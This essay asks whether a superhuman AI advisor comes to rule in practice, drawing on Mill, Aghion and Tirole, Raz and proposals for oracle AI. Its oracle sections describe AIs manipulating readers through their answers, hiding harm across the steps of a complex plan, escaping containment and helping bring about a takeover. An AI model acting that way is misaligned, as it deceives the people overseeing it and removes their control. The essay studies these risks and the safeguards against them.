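# Whether a superhuman AI advisor becomes a ruler in practice

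## What it means for an advisor to rule

An advisor recommends, and somebody else decides. A minister advised by civil servants, or a patient advised by a doctor, keeps the recognised right to ignore the advice. Many people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) would let an AI system advise the humans who govern but would not let it govern, however wise and kind it was. This distinction is harder to maintain when the advice is superhuman, meaning reliably better than the best human judgement on the matter in question. A president who gets a worse result nearly every time she overrules her advisor has a good reason to stop overruling it, and after some years of following its advice, it may be hard to say who governs.

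Keeping AI in an advisory role is now close to a stock answer. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well language models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a sample question about whether it would be bad for superintelligent AI to take control of human affairs. The sample reply labelled "bad" recommends transferring decision-making authority to the machines as soon as possible, while the "good" one recommends using AI as a tool to inform human decisions, with democratic oversight.

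### The case against a good despot

The older version of the problem concerns a human ruler. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill disputed the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He objected even after granting his opponents nearly everything, including good laws, honest officials and fair taxes, which he noted would require a monarch who was all-seeing as well as good.

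His objections and those of later writers fall into five groups. One is that subjects cannot verify that the ruler is benevolent, because a ruler who means well and one who only seems to can look the same to them. Rost (2026), in the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether the usual tests of good government can work on a superintelligent ruler. Rost adds that a great gap in ability makes this problem worse, because citizens may be unable to tell whether the ruler treats them as equals even when it does.

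Power also attracts people who want to capture it and corrupts those who hold it. With AI, the owners are the obvious people to worry about. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the risk that law enforcement by AI agents will give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control those agents.

Nobody can remove or correct a despot who goes wrong. A good despot may also be followed by a bad one, and Mill thought good despots made bad successors easier to impose. In his example, the mild rule of Augustus had worn away the spirit the Romans would have needed to resist Tiberius. Finally, good rule without consent is still not self-government. In Mill's despotism, someone else decides everything that concerns the people, and their capacity to think about public affairs withers because nothing depends on what they think.

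The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to guardianship, the rule of those who know best, partly because no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have it, in which case that part of Dahl's argument would fail. The objection from self-government does not depend on incompetence, and Mill raised it against a ruler he had already credited with "superhuman mental activity".

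If the AI remains an advisor, though, all five objections seem not to apply. Even if nobody can verify its good intentions, the human can refuse advice that looks wrong. Anyone who captures the system can offer advice but cannot give orders. Voters can remove the official who listened to it, and anyone harmed by the decision can take that official to court. When the official leaves office, the ordinary rules of succession apply. The people govern themselves through their representatives to the same extent as before. Mill's subjects could at most hope that the despot would let them make suggestions, but here the superhuman AI is the one limited to making suggestions.

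### Formal and real authority

That defence assumes that the human really decides, which may not follow from having the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often have limited real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

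Their model has a superior, the principal, and a subordinate, the agent. Several projects are possible, at least one of them disastrous, and at first neither party can tell them apart. Each can work to learn which is which. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal's best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite may be a different project, and if it goes ahead she can expect only a fraction α of *B*. This fraction measures how closely their aims agree.

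When the principal has learned the facts she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent thinks. When she has not, she faces a choice between the agent's proposal, doing nothing, and a blind pick that might land on the disaster. Nothing is worth zero and the proposal is worth α*B* on average, so she approves it. She keeps the formal authority, and the agent has the real authority. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is

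*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The superior approves what the subordinate proposes because that is her best option, not because she is gullible. This requires only that the subordinate know much more than she does and that their aims not conflict too sharply.

The model has a further consequence that matters more for superhuman advice. How hard should the principal work to inform herself? If she learns the facts she gets *B*; if she does not, she can expect *e*α*B*. Learning is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Suppose that *B* is 100. With a mediocre agent who finds the answer half the time and whose favourite is worth half of hers, learning is worth 75. With an agent who finds it 99 times in 100 and whose favourite is worth 90% of hers, it is worth about 11. The better the advisor and the closer its aims to the decider's, the less reason the decider has to check, and as α and *e* approach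 1 the reason vanishes. (The numbers are only illustrations; the formula is the paper's.)

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the principal wants to resist. An overloaded principal, with many subordinates to supervise, has less attention for each and approves more proposals that do not suit her. Urgency has the same effect. If investigating delays a project whose value runs out at a fixed date, the principal investigates less as that date approaches, and if she trusts the agent's aims enough, she approves without investigating. Heads of government are usually both overloaded and short of time.

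Formal authority is still useful to an ignorant principal. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole vary the payoffs so that one of the projects an agent might plausibly propose would leave her worse off than doing nothing. She can then withhold approval until the agent shows that the proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if the information is what they call hard, meaning that she can verify it once she has it. She has to treat soft information as a mere suggestion. Her power over a superhuman advisor therefore depends heavily on which kind of information it supplies. A proof that a human can check is hard information, but a forecast based on a million correlations probably is not.

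Two cautions apply when extending this to AI. First, the agent in the model is an employee with perks and a career. An AI system may have nothing comparable, though its aims can still differ from the decider's because of how its developer trained it. Second, the model counts every loss of control as a loss of profit, so a principal whose aims match the agent's perfectly loses nothing by approving everything the agent proposes. Mill would say she has still lost something, which the model leaves out.

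### Kings in name

The Merovingian kings of the Franks are the usual example of formal authority without real power. According to the ninth-century courtier Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, the last of them had little besides his title, his long hair and beard, and one country estate with a small income. He answered ambassadors as if on his own responsibility, but in words "suggested to him, or even imposed upon him". The mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, ran everything else. W. W. Norton's *The Empire of Charlemagne*, a textbook account, dates the start of this arrangement to 687, when a nobleman named Pepin became mayor and began to use royal authority while pretending to be the king's servant.

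The entry for 749 in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* (1905) records that a later Pepin sent two churchmen to ask the pope about kings who had the title but no real power. The pope replied that it would be better to give the title of king to the man who had the power. Pepin then became king, and the last Merovingian had his hair cut off and went to a monastery.

The historian Rosamond McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, gives reason to distrust this story. Einhard wrote some seventy years after the event, under the family that had taken the throne, and the earlier annals are open to the same suspicion. She doubts that the pope had any part in the change of 751. The sixteenth-century lawyer Hotman had already suspected that the new dynasty found clever men to exaggerate the idleness of the old one. So the Merovingians serve better as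 an illustration than as evidence. Pepin also differs from an AI advisor in that he was the king's enforcer as well as his right-hand man, and nobody supposes that he ruled because his advice was so good. But Einhard's remark that the king's answers to ambassadors were "suggested to him, or even imposed upon him" does carry over to the AI case, since an ambassador could not have told which it was.

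*Legitimacy* is the moral right to rule. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's acceptance of the rule as rightful, which a survey can measure. Pipin's anointing could give him perceived legitimacy without settling whether he had the right to rule. Mill's good despotism is widely accepted, since its subjects consent to give up their own part in affairs, and he condemns it for that. An advisor with a record of excellent advice is likely to win acceptance, and people may mistake that acceptance for a right to rule. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes this as a leap from being better at detecting errors to having the authority to choose which errors to correct. The philosopher David Estlund calls a similar inference the expert/boss fallacy, while Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows that superior judgement can give someone a right to direct others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence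 is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) takes the stricter view that even a technically correct decision by an AI lacks legitimacy without due process.

Mill's own reasoning also offers some support for the advisory arrangement. He imagined a despot who allowed a free press and elected councils and then did what public opinion wanted. Such a ruler would have absolute power in law and very little in practice. Yet Mill would not call the citizens free, because the monarch could take back their liberty at any moment. By the same reasoning, an AI whose recommendations always prevail has influence only as long as humans allow it, provided they can still take their power back, so it matters whether they can.

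### What to ask of an arrangement

Anyone who claims that an AI advisor is superhuman has to show it separately for each domain. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* notes that an AI system sees more than people do in the areas where its designers built it to, and that its training data and training objective bias what it picks out. Showing superiority also requires results that somebody can score, which is easy in a board game but much harder for a pension reform, where the results take decades to arrive and people disagree about what would count as success. Where nobody has shown that the advisor is superhuman, the argument for rubber-stamping its advice fails, though people may still get into the habit of doing so.

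Andrew Sorota's 2025 essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an automated advisor can come to rule in public offices. Officials with a backlog rely on whatever looks objective, and its recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Clerks seldom override it, partly because the institution discourages this and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota's example is the Dutch government's automated system for policing welfare benefits, which was not superhuman but led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and helped to bring down the government in 2021.

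Five questions help to tell an advisor from a ruler in a particular case.

One test of whether an advisor rules is how often the human overrides its advice, and whether those overrides are any good. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for subordinates who never propose what they expect to be rejected. A low count may mean that the decider has stopped checking the advice, or that she checks it every time and finds nothing wrong. Aghion and Tirole also describe a superior who holds back on small matters to encourage initiative but steps in on large ones, which they distinguish from rubber-stamping. So the quality of the overrides matters too. If they make things worse on average, the veto is real but harms the people it is supposed to protect.

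An advisor who chooses the questions and the options has agenda-setting power. In the 1997 model, the agent decides how much of what he has learned to report, and the principal chooses from that. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) counts shaping people's options and beliefs as ways of exercising power over them, alongside directly helping or harming them. A count of overrides will miss this kind of power, because a decider who rejects half of what she receives may still be choosing among options that someone else selected.

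*Could the human do without the advisor?* Mill observed that hardly anyone bothers to think when their thinking will have no outward effect, and the formula for the principal's effort implies the same. If an office can no longer do the work alone, its right to dismiss the advisor is worth little.

An advisor that rules may be the instrument of someone out of sight who can alter or replace it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships between people and AI as "layered", because the company that provides the system also shapes what passes between the two. For Lazar, power lies with whoever has effective control. That is the designers or operators if they control the system, but perhaps the system itself if it learns for itself and works at a speed and scale beyond their control.

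*Who answers for the result?* Rost adopts a division of accountability into access to the reasons for a decision, a duty to justify it before some forum, and the possibility of sanctions. When a human signs the decision, there is still someone to sanction, at least on paper, but access to the reasons is weaker if the signer can only say that the system recommended it. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of who held real authority, so that directors with few activities to oversee, for example, would bear more liability than directors with many.

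Safeguards that address separate questions may still fail together, so strength in one might not make up for weakness in another. Rost tested an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements, including accountability, the ability to correct the ruler and freedom from domination, and found structural failures in four. He also found that checks which work independently when the gap in ability is moderate begin to fail together when it is extreme, because each relies on the same human capacity for oversight. His argument is conceptual and concerns an AI with binding power, and he concedes that no existing institution meets all six requirements perfectly. But checks on an advisor without binding power also depend on that capacity. An official who cannot judge the advice will have trouble overriding it well, noticing a missing option, choosing a better advisor,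 or explaining the decision to a court.

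## The proposal to build AI that only answers questions

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building an *oracle AI*, a system designed to do nothing except answer questions. They mostly wanted to stop a powerful system from escaping human control, and they wrote less about who would govern. But they tried to build the advisor's limits into the machine, as well as into rules about who approves decisions.

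### Tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on the forum LessWrong why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. Karnofsky (2012) thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and which the driver can adjust or ignore. In his account, both an agent and a tool calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring options. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the code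 that acts.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which he took to be systems that had their own goals and were confined by their makers. He thought a tool had no goals and so no reason to trick anyone.

In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had already asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that used its predictions to pursue a goal. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be.

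Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, made a different objection in the discussion under Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He accepted that tools might be somewhat safer, but denied that getting the mathematics right for a tool was much easier than for an agent. The difficulty appears when the tool has to explain its answer. It could explain a plan in many ways, so it needs a standard for choosing one. If the standard is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs, the program has to model her and choose words for their effect on her. If the standard is that she should end up better off, a false explanation may score higher than a true one. Either way, the program selects its output by its effect on a person, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do.

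Academic work on oracles was cautious too. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, found considerable difficulties even in this narrow approach. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, rates oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs but lists remaining dangers, including traps, social engineering and people "simply becoming dependent" on the oracle. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles with genies, which carry out one command at a time, and sovereigns, which pursue long-term aims on their own. He thought the three differed more in the precautions they allowed than in what they made possible, since the owner of a good enough oracle could ask it how to build a genie or a sovereign.

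### A plan in forty steps

Restricting an AI to answering questions removes some risks. A system that can only display text cannot itself move money, break into computers or copy itself elsewhere, provided its containment works. Its mistakes also have no effect until a human acts on them.

Limiting an AI to answering questions leaves the risks that come from the answers themselves. Suppose a finance minister asks a superhuman advisor how to halve unemployment in five years without raising inflation, and gets a plan with 40 steps. Step 4 changes how much capital banks must hold against small loans, step 11 delays a bond sale by six weeks, and step 23 merges two port authorities. Every step is legal and looks harmless. The minister's staff can assess any one of them, but the case for the plan depends on how the steps work together, and 40 steps make 780 pairs, as well as many larger combinations.

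Ministers who must sign each step of the AI's plan would block anything openly monstrous. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that responds to a request to prevent human suffering with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. No sane operator would choose the first. But this protection works only when the harm in a plan is obvious. If steps 11, 23 and 31 together leave the country's food imports dependent on one company's software, nobody will learn that from signing them one at a time.

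Deleting a step doesn't help much either. If the minister deletes step 23 because she dislikes port mergers, she cannot tell whether that step was dangerous or was what made step 24 safe. She knows that her changes to earlier plans usually made them worse, so she signs all 40 steps. An agent with the power to carry out the plan itself would have produced roughly the same result sooner.

Karnofsky's tool lists the intermediate effects to expect, so officials can use the delay to compare them with events and stop if the forecasts fail. A careful ministry would catch an incompetent advisor this way, but it would not catch an advisor with accurate forecasts and wrong aims until the harmful step arrived. By then, stopping might do more harm than continuing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the plan's purpose remains soft information, which officials cannot verify, even after its forecasts have come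 due and become hard information.

The minister could refuse any plan she does not understand. That would give her real control, but her government would lose much of the advice that makes the advisor superhuman. One commenter under Karnofsky's post thought that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from following big, complicated plans without really understanding them, and that people who did so might unknowingly help it take over the world.

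The restriction also doesn't constrain the AI's owner. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people can misuse even a safe and successfully contained oracle.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

An oracle rewarded for accuracy can score well by predicting the future correctly or by giving an answer that causes the predicted outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a *counterfactual oracle* to prevent the second. They assumed the worst about its abilities, including that some answer would persuade its users to release it.

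Somebody asks the oracle for a number *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it produces an answer *o*. Before anyone sees the answer, a chance event with a small probability decides whether to erase it. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. If there is an erasure, no human ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and gives a reward for closeness. The reward is therefore

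*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there was not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose average is highest for an answer equal to the expected value of *F*. The negative of the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a common choice.

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and then only if the answer is right. It therefore gains nothing by flattering, frightening or persuading its readers. Because it must answer before it is decided whether to erase the answer, it gives an honest forecast every time, and people get to read most of these forecasts.

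Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of the fixed figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on public forecasts, because a company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

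That error is the price of the design, and the same numbers show what the price buys. An oracle scored on its public forecasts would do best to announce a profit of 10.5 for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is exactly 10.5. It would look perfectly accurate, having raised the profit by 4.5 itself. (The arithmetic is not in the paper, but it follows from the rule.)

The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to manipulate, provided nobody can tamper with the automatic scoring. The operators get a forecast for a world in which nobody read the forecast. For a minister who wants to know what will happen if she does nothing, that may be the right forecast. The questions must also be ones that an automatic system can later score. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an answer is erased. After an erasure, the operators must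 not put the same question to a second oracle, since the first might then base its answer on what people will do once they have read the second one's. A government would have to go without the answer on those occasions, even in a crisis.

If the 40-step plan is erased before anyone reads it, nobody carries it out, and there is no result to score. The method suits forecasts about plans that humans have already written, but it is hard to see how it could reward a new plan. It also does nothing to reduce dependence, because a minister can rubber-stamp an honest forecast as easily as a dishonest one.

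Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick an answer from a list that humans have checked, which might be as short as yes or no. It can handle some questions that have no clear right answer. To find the most promising research project on a list, for example, a funder could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice did. The humans who write the list also keep control over which options are considered. But people do read these answers, so the oracle may still bring about what it predicts. Splitting a long answer between two oracles is also risky, because parts that seem harmless separately can form a harmful message when combined.

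### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a larger version of the same idea, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train it to explain what people do and say, whereas current language models learn to imitate or please people. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that changes the result, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This is similar to the counterfactual oracle, but without the erasures.

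They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But this is a research plan, and they had not yet built the system they describe as "safe by design".

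Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for their Scientist AI. The first two, helping human scientists and helping researchers build more capable AI safely, are advisory. In the third, it works as a guardrail on AI agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and allowing the action only if the risk is within limits that people have set. This may be the best use for it, but a system that can block an action has some formal power to decide. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a second copy that would withhold a forecast if publishing it would, for instance, influence an election. A minister who relied on this system might not know which forecasts it had withheld.

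### From advising to acting

Even if an oracle works, its owner may not want to keep it as one. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that in his job he usually starts by writing a program that answers a question. Once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that he had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors.

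Branwen's essay generalizes from this habit and makes two arguments. The first is economic. An agent does not wait for a human to read, approve and carry out each step, so its owner will beat a competitor whose AI only advises. The second is that agents will also be more intelligent. Choosing which data to collect, which program to run or how long to work on a problem is a kind of action, and a system that learns to make those choices well will learn faster and give better answers than one that cannot make them. If both arguments are right, people who stick to tools will be slower and get worse advice.

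The second part is easier to dispute. AI systems learn much of what they know in advance, from enormous collections of data. A translation app will never process as much text in use as its developer already has, so letting it act would add little to what it learns. Drexler (2019) gives the best reply to the whole argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objects to picturing superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. In his alternative, general ability comes from many AI services that each do a limited task, and some of these services develop new ones. Agents are one product among others. Competition would then push people to automate tasks, but not to hand everything to one system with its own aims.

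Events have supported the economic part of Branwen's argument. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on generalist agents, and products that operate a web browser or write and run software for the user are now common. Tallinn's loop was also close to what happened, since developers make an agent from a question-answering language model largely by giving it tools and letting it run repeatedly. The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models acquired a surprising amount of general ability from predicting text, without acting on anything, but developers have since improved them by training them on tasks through trial and error. Drexler's reply still partly holds, because a company can use an agent for a narrow job without giving it any wider aim, but it is weaker now that the same general model does so many of the jobs.

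Governments may be slower than trading firms to drop human approval. In share trading, a firm that waits for approval loses to one that does not, and a commenter said in 2012 that automated high-frequency trading made up over half of all share trading. Parliaments set the pace of a pension reform and face no such competition. The pressure is stronger in offices that handle thousands of similar cases, where the human signature is the slowest step. The United Arab Emirates already plans to use autonomous agents in government.

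Karnofsky considered the possibility of a race. He thought that anyone who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures were the way to stop them. This is reasonable advice for stopping a reckless programmer, but it is harder to apply when the government that would have to enforce the measures is also in the race.

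## Whether a ruler ought to follow better advice: Raz's theory of authority

A minister whose AI advisor is honest and safely contained still has to decide when to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that she will approve nearly everything the advisor proposes once it knows much more than she does and shares most of her aims. Whether she ought to is a separate question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He called his theory the service conception because it holds that an authority is justified only by the help it gives the people who follow it.

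Raz was thinking mainly of laws and officials, but his theory seems to imply that a superhuman advisor has authority over the minister it advises, and that she has a duty to obey it. If so, people who limited AI to giving advice would still have created a ruler with a right to rule.

### The service conception

According to Raz's *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members have reasons to want a well-run club, even if they have no opinion about toys, and the board should act on those reasons. A ban that only suited the chairman would not meet this requirement.

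Raz's *normal justification thesis* concerns when such directives bind. Raz wrote that the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably follow B's own reasons better by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This compares two policies over a range of cases, so A can have authority over B and still be wrong sometimes. Whether A has authority also varies from person to person. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) discusses Raz's example of a pharmacologist who, as an expert on drugs, need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on other subjects.

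A binding directive also replaces some of B's reasons, a claim Raz called the *pre-emption thesis*. The directive is a reason "not to be added to all other relevant reasons when assessing what to do". Raz compared it to a court judgment, where the judge has already weighed both sides' arguments, so the loser may not weigh them again when deciding whether to comply. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, contrasts a colleague's request to attend a meeting, which a busy person can weigh against her other work, with the boss's order, which settles the matter. B may still think about the replaced reasons but must not act on them. Raz called a reason not to act on other reasons an *exclusionary reason*.

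The *independence condition* exempts matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to befriend. Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise they would find the right authority only by luck. He concluded that "to exist authorities must be knowable" (quoted in Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). How much checking is reasonable depends on how important the matter is.

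Unlike the reasons that apply to a yacht club member, most of the reasons that apply to a minister in office are other people's interests. The dependence thesis therefore requires her advisor to base its recommendations on citizens' needs and the law. An advisor that secretly favoured its developer would fail this requirement. So would one that had learned to recommend whatever would get the minister re-elected, although she might be slow to object.

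The normal justification thesis would give the advisor authority over some ministers on some subjects. A former central banker might have good reason to follow it on vaccines and much less reason on interest rates. The reverse might be true of her successor, a doctor. Where the thesis applied, the advice would pre-empt a minister's own weighing of the reasons. For example, she should not weigh a recommendation about flood defences against her own estimate of the cost, because the advisor has already taken the cost into account.

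The independence condition is harder to apply. A minister's wish to make up her own mind counts for little, since she holds her power on behalf of others. The citizens' interest in governing themselves counts for much more, and Mill's objection to the good despot applies here. If a people ought to decide for itself whether to go to war or rewrite its constitution, even at the risk of deciding badly, then no advisor has authority on those matters, however good its advice.

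### How often to override

A small model shows how strong the case for following better advice can be. Suppose a minister must answer many yes/no questions. Before anyone looks into a question, yes and no are equally likely to be right. She gets 70% of the answers right, her advisor gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent, so the advisor is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. The table shows the average result for 1,000 questions.

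| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister right | 665 | 35 |
| Minister wrong | 285 | 15 |

The minister and the advisor disagree on 320 questions, and the advisor is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. The minister makes 50 mistakes if she always follows the advice and 300 if she always prefers her own answer. If she can't tell when the advisor is wrong and overrides it in half of their disagreements, she makes about 175, so she does best by always following the advice.

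Raz made the same argument without figures. He considered someone who gives an authority's judgement extra weight, treating its reasons as perhaps 20% stronger than they seem to her. In a passage Quigley quotes, he answered that she will make only as many mistakes as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, but will keep making her own, more frequent mistakes when she still disagrees.

In this model, the minister's own opinion still helps her judge how reliable the advice is. When she and the advisor agree, they are right on 665 of 680 questions, or about 98%, compared with 89% when she follows it against her own judgement. She might therefore take the advice either way, but choose a reversible version of the policy when she disagrees.

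Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the advice is compromised, because an outsider, the developer or the system itself has turned it against her aims. Following compromised advice costs *L*, where an ordinary mistake costs 1. If she always follows the advice, her average loss per question is

(1 − *p*) × 0.05 + *p* × *L*.

If she always decides for herself, it is 0.30. Overriding whenever she disagrees therefore pays once

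*p* > 0.25 / (*L* − 0.05).

If compromised advice is no worse than an ordinary mistake (*L* = 1), she should keep following the advice until about 26% of it is compromised. The threshold falls to about 2.5%, or one recommendation in 40, if compromised advice is ten times as bad, and to one in 400 if it is a hundred times as bad.

High stakes alone do not justify overriding the advice. If an honest mistake about a nuclear reactor would be as disastrous as sabotage, *L* is still 1 and the minister should still follow the advice, because she is six times as likely as the advisor to make one. The threshold falls when someone who controlled the advice could do much more damage with it than an honest mistake would. This is more likely when she is choosing who commands the army than when she is setting a speed limit.

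The formula assumes that the minister always loses 1 when she makes a mistake on her own. If she might choose the saboteur's answer without advice and lose *L*, the threshold for *L* = 10 rises to about 3.4%. The formula also assumes she has only two choices, although a real minister could delay the decision or consult somebody else.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the minister is equally likely to be right on every question. Real people know more about some cases than others, and Quigley points out that this is true even of non-experts. He calls this *accidental expertise*. In his example, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic, and a woman living beside a boundary has a sick relative a few streets away on the other side. She knows little about epidemics, but she knows that the officials did not consider her street when they drew the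 boundary.

A minister might similarly learn over dinner that the crane operators are about to strike at the port where her advisor wants to send the grain. Suppose that one question in 20 depends on a fact that only she knows. On those questions she is right 90% of the time and the advisor 50%, though the advisor is still right 95% of the time overall. If she overrides it on those questions and follows it on the rest, her mistakes fall from 50 in 1,000 to 30. She would lose this whole gain only if she also wrongly believed she had inside knowledge on about 70 of the other questions, and overrode the advisor on them with her usual 70% accuracy.

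But an advisor, unlike a law, can be told new facts, which weakens this example. The woman at the boundary cannot explain her circumstances to a travel ban, but the minister can tell her advisor about the strike and ask again. The advisor then knows everything she knows, and the figures in the table apply again. This will not work for secrets she may not share or hunches she cannot put into words, and it does not help if she has learned that somebody has tampered with the advisor.

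The model also assumes that her mistakes are independent of the advisor's. If both rely on the same bad statistics, or if she gets her opinions from its briefings, they will tend to be wrong together, which strengthens the case for following the advisor. In the extreme case, where the advisor is wrong only on questions that she also gets wrong, she is never right when they disagree. But then she can't catch its mistakes, and her agreement is no evidence that its advice is good.

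The most serious omission is disagreement about goals. A figure of 95% makes sense only if there is a right answer to score against. Suppose that closing a rural hospital would shorten waiting times in the city but add 40 minutes to some ambulance journeys. An advisor may forecast both effects very well, but people will still disagree about how many shorter waits would make up for the longer journeys. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, a study of using AI to summarise what a population wants, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that asking the public does not supply a fixed right answer either, because a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures people use to represent it.

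The usual remedy is to let the minister choose the goals and the advisor choose the means. This works for some questions, but it is harder to maintain when the advice is a 40-step plan and many of the steps trade one group's interests against another's without anyone asking her whether to make the trade.

### Believing advice and obeying orders

A minister who ought never to override her advisor might still have no duty to obey it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued for this distinction with a case about retirement savings. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) describes the case and Raz's reply. Darwall supposed that he would provide better for his old age by simply following a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis then seems to give her authority over him. Yet on Darwall's view she has no right to his obedience, and he does not wrong her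 if he keeps his money in a drawer.

Raz agreed that the expert had no authority over Darwall's actions, but denied that the case refuted his theory. He said her authority is over what Darwall should believe. If she is an expert, Darwall should believe that the pension fund she names is the right choice. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so the thesis no longer applies. McBride finds two principles behind this reply. First, an instruction carries no authority on a point if both parties know equally well what to do about that point after the instruction is given. Second, someone has authority on a point only if the other person can know that she knows better.

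A minister who knows her advisor's record is in the position Darwall describes. On the 320 questions where they disagree, the advisor's recommendation is a good reason to change her mind. Once she does, she is acting on her own belief, and a duty to obey would add nothing.

According to Raz, an instruction creates a duty when it does more than report an expert's opinion. The standard example is a rule about which side of the road to drive on, because either side would do and the rule makes one of them right. Governments need many such rules, and an AI advisor could suggest excellent ones. But a suggestion does not coordinate people until someone with the recognised right to make rules adopts it, and in an advisory arrangement that person is the minister.

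Raz's reply has drawbacks. McBride notes that, given these two principles, the thesis would not by itself count the financial expert as an authority even over belief, though everyone agrees that she is one. The reply also fits awkwardly with advice given without reasons. If the minister learns that she should delay a bond sale but not why, she has caught up with her advisor on only that point, and tomorrow she will be as ignorant as before. Raz could answer that tomorrow she will again hear the advice, believe it and have nothing left to obey. That seems right to me as an account of duty, but a person who catches up in this way every day for ten years is very dependent on the advisor.

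McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, gives a further reason to separate advice from orders. Under Raz's definition, exercising authority means performing the kind of act that people generally perform to change what others have reason to do, such as issuing a command. Someone who copies her neighbour's gardening methods is not obeying the neighbour, who has not told her to do anything. Raz did think that expert advice could "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". McMyler doubts this, because Raz's pre-emptive reasons are reasons about other reasons, and McMyler does not see how a reason for belief could be one.

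Adams similarly argues that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand deference. A stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop smoking may be right about what the smoker has reason to do, but the smoker can still question his standing to demand it. Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that genuine authority entails accountability for compliance. If a minister ignores good advice and a town floods, the residents can hold her to account, but the advisor seems to have no complaint of its own.

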